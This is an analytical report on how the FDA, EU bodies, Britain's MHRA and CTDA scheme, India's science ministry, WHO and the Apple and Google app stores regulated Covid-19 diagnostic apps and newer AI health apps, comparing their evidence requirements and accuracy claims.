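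On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or images, and asked for comments on how to assess their risks and test them before and after launch. The agency acknowledged that these devices may carry risks that older software does not. A chatbot can answer the same question in different ways, so a test of one set of answers may not predict how it will answer later.

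The paper proposes judging a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A program that drafts a note for a doctor to check would score low on independence. A chatbot that tells a breathless person at home that they do not need a doctor would score high on both, because nobody checks the answer and a mistake could be fatal.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, supports this general approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It wants the FDA to exclude software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. Groups representing doctors and other health care providers have a different priority. They want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools, Vaidya (2026)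 reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that by November the FDA had received hundreds of comments and was still planning its policy.

### The case for and against lighter regulation

Review before launch takes time, and a full accuracy study would have delayed the CDC's symptom checker in March 2020, when people most needed advice. Much of that advice could have appeared in a leaflet without FDA review. The Chamber adds that badly designed rules could discourage investment and keep useful tools from patients, including those in areas with few doctors.

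The main objection to the FDA's lenient treatment of symptom checkers is that it assumes they are low-risk, and the evidence for this is mixed. In the comparison of four national tools, the American checker was one of two that gave unsafe advice. Under enforcement discretion, the FDA did not require developers to look for such errors before launch. A short test on written cases could have found some of them within days, without a long review.

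US law already required permission to market an app for diagnosing Covid-19, so lenient rules do not explain the exaggerated claims about cough and eye apps. Those claims mostly came from research papers, press releases and interviews, before any product was on sale. The FDA reviews a device when a company wants to market it, and MIT's model became famous without reaching that stage. Stricter marketing rules would have done little to correct the headlines about it.

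## How other authorities, health bodies and app stores responded

In the United States, a company needed the FDA's permission to market an app that detected Covid-19. No public authority in the European Union gave such permission. Makers decided whether their own products met the legal requirements and applied the CE mark themselves, although for some products an outside body had to check part of their work first.

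### When an app needed an outside check in Europe

Intended use matters in EU law, as it does in the United States. According to BfArM's *What is a medical device?*, medical devices are products, including software, for diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. An app that tells users they have Covid-19 would therefore need a CE mark, but under a different law from a swab test. The European Commission's *COVID-19 tests* (2021) distinguishes in vitro tests, which examine a specimen such as blood, from tests done directly on the patient, such as CT scans. A photo of an eye or a recording of a cough is not a specimen, so an app that analyzed either would fall under the general law on medical devices, as a CT scanner does.

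In early 2021, makers of swab tests for health workers could declare that their own products complied. For home tests, a notified body (an independent organization that national authorities appoint to check products) also had to confirm that the design and instructions suited untrained users. Notified bodies usually did this by reading documents rather than trying out the test. Whether devices under the general law needed a notified body depended on their risk class. Makers of devices in class I, the lowest class, could assess themselves, according to the European Commission's *Software and apps*. Many health app makers did so, according to Kyhlstedt's *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe*.

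The EU had no binding minimum for the sensitivity or specificity of Covid-19 tests, whose performance only had to be adequate for the purpose the maker described. The European Commission objected to companies announcing that they had "received" or "obtained" a CE mark for a Covid-19 test, because nobody had granted them one.

A stricter regulation for general medical devices took effect on 26 May 2021. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for diagnostic decisions is at least class IIa, or higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. All of these classes require assessment by a notified body. A similar change for in vitro tests followed a year later.

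| Product | Outside check in early 2021 | Outside check under the newer regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Swab test for health workers | None | Notified body (highest risk class) |
| Swab test for home use | Notified body, for design and instructions | Notified body (highest risk class) |
| App that diagnoses from a cough or photo | None if class I | Notified body (class IIa or above) |

Semic RF announced its eye-scan app six weeks before Rule 11 took effect. If the company could have justified class I and declared compliance in time, it could have kept selling the app for years without an outside check. Kyhlstedt gives May 2025 as the end of the transition for products approved under the old rules, but the EU later extended it to the end of 2028 for many of them, under certain conditions.

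National authorities could act against a product once it was on sale. By February 2021, several countries had banned some test kits, mostly rapid antibody tests, and other kits could not enter the market because their paperwork was insufficient or wrong. Authorities therefore enforced the rules for kits, but this is not evidence about apps.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties for high-risk AI systems. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, The National Law Review reported that month. For AI in products that already need an outside check under other EU laws, which includes most diagnostic software, the duties now apply from 2 August 2028.

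### Germany's special approvals and a question in the European Parliament

An EU country could also let a product onto its own market before the maker completed the CE procedure, if this helped protect public health. In spring 2021, several rapid antigen tests were on sale in Germany with temporary special approvals from BfArM, according to PTA IN LOVE. The test maker Bioperfectus (2021) reported that for home tests, BfArM considered how well the test detected infections, using an evaluation by the Paul Ehrlich Institute, a federal research institute and regulator. BfArM also considered whether people could take the sample and follow the instructions.

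Semic RF had no such approval. tech360.tv reported that the company was waiting for BfArM's permission to market the app in the EU, but a special approval would have been valid only in Germany. To sell the app in other EU countries, the company needed a CE mark, which BfArM does not issue. The app apparently never went on sale. The approval rules may have stopped it, or the company may have had no working product to sell.

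The claim still reached the European Parliament, where Daniel Buda, a Romanian member, put a written question to the Commission titled "Real or sci-fi?". Doerries and Dabrowski had attributed the 95% "hit rate" to the company, but Buda wrote "The test is 95% accurate" without attribution. He also wrote that specialists had isolated the shade of pink specific to the coronavirus, and repeated that the app could process a million scans per second, which has no bearing on whether the results are right.

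Buda asked how far buying the app at European level could help with testing at concerts and festivals, if it proved to be that accurate. The idea was plausible, since the Commission was already organizing joint purchases of Covid-19 tests. But he did not ask who had measured the 95%, or how. The Commission had no power to approve the app.

### Advice from the British regulator

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the United Kingdom. Its page written for the pandemic, *Regulatory status of software (including apps) used in the diagnosis*, listed software that contributes to diagnosis, including AI, as likely to be a medical device. Medical devices needed a CE mark or, later, its British equivalent.

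According to the MHRA's *Advice for members of the public and professional users*, an app is probably a medical device if it tells you that you have a disease or gives you a percentage risk of having it. The eye-scan app and MIT's planned cough app would both have met this description. Users could report such an app if they could not find a mark on it, but the MHRA had exempted some software during the pandemic, so a missing mark did not prove that an app was illegal.

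According to MHRA's *Advice for manufacturers*, makers needed "adequate clinical evidence" to add Covid-19 to the uses of an app that already had a mark. A company with an approved app for asthma coughs, for instance, could not start advertising it for Covid-19 without that evidence. Makers of new apps could apply for an exemption or for a faster clinical investigation.

The agency set numerical targets for only one kind of Covid-19 app, the test reader, which interprets a photo of a rapid swab test. Makers had to test the reader on at least 100 positive, 1,000 negative and 50 void samples for each brand of test it was meant to read, using data that had not been used to develop it. The targets were a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 99.9%. If a reader identified 97 of 100 positives correctly, the exact 95% confidence interval would run from 91.5% to 99.4%, so its true sensitivity could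 still be below the target.

The targets for test readers were so high partly because recognizing a line on a plastic strip is far easier than recognizing an infection from an eye. Still, the maker of a test reader knew exactly what evidence to provide, while the maker of a cough app knew only that its evidence had to be adequate.

It is hard to tell how often the MHRA acted against an app. In July 2021 somebody asked for its records of complaints from health professionals about apps for diagnosing or checking symptoms at home. The agency replied in *Freedom of Information request* (2022) that it had received fewer than five such incident reports since January 2020, and that the law prevented it from disclosing details of any investigation into a particular company.

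A number that small is not good evidence that the apps were safe. The national symptom checker had given unsafe advice in the four-country comparison. A doctor who treats a patient after such advice may never learn that an app was involved, and may not think to report it as a device incident.

### Britain's approval scheme for Covid-19 tests

The British government decided that makers' own declarations were not enough for swab tests. Its *Statutory review of the Coronavirus Test Device Approvals (CTDA) process* (2022) describes an influx of poor tests whose claimed performance nobody had independently verified. As with many apps, buyers had only the makers' figures to go on, and the authorities would step in only if a problem came up after a test was on sale.

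The government introduced compulsory approval in July 2021. Officials reviewed each maker's data but did not test the product themselves. The UK government's *The Medical Devices (Coronavirus Test Device Approvals) (Amendment) Regulations 2021* (2021) set these minimums, and the whole 95% confidence interval had to lie above them:

| Type of test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Antigen | 60% | 93% |
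| Molecular, without a purification step | 70% | 93% |
| Molecular, with a purification step | 93% | 97% |

The antigen figures apply to the bottom of the confidence interval rather than the measured result, so they are stricter than they look next to WHO's 80% and 97%. In a study with 100 infected people, an antigen test had to detect about 70 of them to pass. A smaller study needed a higher detection rate, which gave companies a reason to run larger ones.

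The scheme does not appear to have covered cough or photo apps. The regulations define a coronavirus test device as an in vitro device that detects a viral antigen or viral RNA, and do not mention software. An app that infers an infection from a sound does not detect antigens or RNA. If the antigen minimums had applied to apps, both XraySetu and ResApp's cough test would have failed on specificity, which was about 75% for XraySetu according to its developers and 58% for ResApp's test in its confirmation study.

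By 28 November 2022, makers had submitted 286 applications. The government had approved 107 and refused 101, makers had withdrawn 22, and the rest were still under review. Most of the refused applications had not followed the guidance on evidence. Fewer had missed the accuracy minimums, so some of the rejected tests may have been accurate but poorly documented. Common faults included studies with too many people with high viral loads, and home tests supported only by data from professional users.

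The review concluded that the scheme had improved the quality of tests on the market. This is plausible, but the government was assessing its own policy. It also could not say how many products had been on sale, because makers did not have to register them in advance. No comparable figures exist for the measures aimed at apps.

The scheme was also slow. Applicants had expected a decision within 20 days, but about 70% of decisions took more than five months. To avoid a shortage, the government meanwhile let some tests stay on sale if they had already passed a public sector evaluation. App makers would have faced the same delays, and a small developer might have struggled with the £6,200 fee (£14,000 for large companies).

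The UK kept compulsory approval for Covid-19 tests after the emergency ended. The government's *Standard CTDA Pathway* (2026), guidance for applicants from March 2026, still covers only molecular and antigen tests, and the MHRA last updated its register of approved products on 2 December 2026. The government has drafted new requirements for these tests, according to its *COVID-19 test approval*.

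The government gathered its own evidence on audio apps through the large cough and voice study. Nine of the 25 people who wrote the paper by Coppock and colleagues worked at the UK Health Security Agency, which also reviewed applications for swab tests. The paper found that audio analysis had no advantage over asking about symptoms. It appeared in December 2022, eight months after free testing for the general public had ended in England, so it came too late to guide people during the worst of the pandemic. The finding could still help a government avoid paying for such an app in the next pandemic.

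### India's science ministry and the World Health Organization

India's Department of Science & Technology, by contrast, promoted XraySetu. The department published the developers' sensitivity and specificity figures, called the performance "excellent", and gave a web address and a WhatsApp number so that any doctor with an X-ray could start using it at once. The announcement included praise from two doctors who had used the service, one of whom had also advised the project. It did not mention a published study or a regulatory review.

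The department had supported ARTPARK, the foundation behind the service, so it was not a neutral judge. It was also not a medical regulator, and science ministries commonly advertise the projects they fund. But a rural doctor could easily assume from the announcement that someone in government had checked the figures. The department also argued that alternatives were necessary because PCR missed some variants. This may have been true of certain PCR tests, but it does not show that an X-ray would detect the infections they missed.

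Even though tests were scarce, the department could have described the service as experimental and asked doctors to send in the PCR results of the patients they had X-rayed. With a few hundred results, the developers could have measured the software's accuracy in the clinics using it.

WHO cannot approve or ban an app, but it advises governments that can. In its June 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI for health, it warned against overestimating the technology's benefits. Its October 2023 advice on regulation addressed the main weakness of the Covid-19 tools more directly, recommending that developers state the intended use and show that the software works on an independent dataset that represents the people it is meant for. WHO also recommended monitoring after launch and stronger clinical evidence for riskier software, with randomized trials as the best evidence for the riskiest. Most of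 this was already in the IMDRF document of 2017, so developers in 2020 could have known what good evidence looked like.

### Apple's rule on who could publish

App stores can act faster than regulators because they decide which apps to offer. By early March 2020, Apple was already turning away coronavirus apps from independent developers. Four of them told CNBC that Apple had rejected apps showing the number of cases in each country, according to MacRumors' *Apple Rejecting Coronavirus Apps Not From Health or Government Organizations* (2020).

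On 14 March, Apple announced a rule limiting who could submit Covid-19 apps. MacRumors' *Apple Says Only Reputable Coronavirus Apps Will Be Accepted on App Store* (2020) lists those allowed: government organizations, health charities, companies "deeply credentialed in health issues", and medical or educational institutions. Apple banned games and entertainment apps about Covid-19. MacStories' *Apple Releases Guidance on Apps Related to COVID-19* explains that eligible developers could get faster review by marking their request as a "Time-Sensitive Event". Google also changed its terms for Covid-19 apps, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Apple & Google Update Terms for COVID-19 Apps*.

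Some developers found Apple's rule confusing. In a thread on Apple's developer forum, *COVID-19 Apps and the App Store policy is unclear 5.1.1*, one posted a rejection notice that required the app to appear under the name of a recognized institution. Another replied that this probably just meant using a company account instead of a personal one. If Apple's reviewers applied the rule that way, almost any registered business could have met it.

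Even a strict reading of the rule would have allowed most of the tools in the earlier sections. MIT is an educational institution, and ResApp was a health company with an established product. The rule covered an app's publisher and sources of information, but the problem with these tools was the evidence for their accuracy. COVID AI, the free X-ray app, was in the App Store in 2020 although its description gave no sensitivity or specificity.

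Apple released its own symptom checker on 27 March 2020 in partnership with the CDC and the White House. Despite this backing, it was among the least accurate tools in the comparison by Munsch and colleagues, who worked for a competitor. Apple's tool was mainly meant to give advice, but the result suggests that a publisher's reputation is a poor guide to accuracy.

The rule probably reduced the number of fraudulent or careless apps. The four known rejections are weak evidence of this, since those apps only displayed statistics. Later that year, US attorneys general wrote to Apple with concerns about Covid-19 apps, and Apple (2020) replied that it allowed only "appropriate entities" to offer them. It also had to respond about Contact Tracing, an app in its store from a developer named Piusworks.

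### AI health apps in 2026

The app stores now also have rules about accuracy claims. Under Apple's guidelines, medical apps "must clearly disclose data and methodology to support accuracy claims". Google bans misleading health functions and requires apps with medical functions to have either proof of regulatory approval or a disclaimer. A 2026 Reuters investigation, republished by Nation.Africa as *AI-powered apps and bots are barging into medicine*, provides some evidence of how well these rules work.

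The app Eureka Health: AI Doctor carried a notice in Apple's store that it was for information only and did not diagnose or treat disease. But its developer invited people to "Become your own doctor" on a website promoting the app, and promised that the AI would diagnose them and connect them to prescriptions. Apple removed the app after Reuters asked about it.

The second case is closer to the Covid-19 apps because it involves a photo and a high accuracy figure. AI Dermatologist assesses skin cancer risk from a picture, and its Lithuanian developer, Acina, claims an accuracy of over 97%. One user told Reuters that he had submitted seven photos of a growth on his arm, and that six of the results gave a 75% to 95% risk of cancer. His dermatologist did not think the growth needed a biopsy. Another user said the app had classified her melanoma as benign. Reuters could not confirm these accounts.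 Neither a few complaints nor a 97% accuracy figure without the sensitivity and specificity behind it can show how often an app is wrong.

Apple and Google removed the app after Reuters contacted them. Google reinstated it after Acina stated more clearly that the app was not a medical device and did not provide diagnoses. Apple also reinstated it briefly, then removed it again because it offered medical measurements, diagnoses or advice without the necessary regulatory clearance. Acina has appealed.

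Apple's second decision is easier to defend, because a disclaimer does not change what an app does with a photo. Under the MHRA's advice, an app that gives users a percentage risk of a disease is probably a medical device, whatever its description says. In both cases, though, the app had passed the stores' review and stayed available until a journalist asked about it. Hundreds of one-star reviews of AI Dermatologist, many complaining about accuracy, had not led to its removal.

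Medtech Insight's *EU Group Calls For Official Health App Assessments* reports that Label2Enable, a European Commission group that works on health app quality, wants an independent organization to certify health apps. The article's headline calls Google and Apple "de facto regulators". A certifier could ask for the study behind an accuracy figure before an app went on sale, and Semic RF would have had trouble meeting that request.
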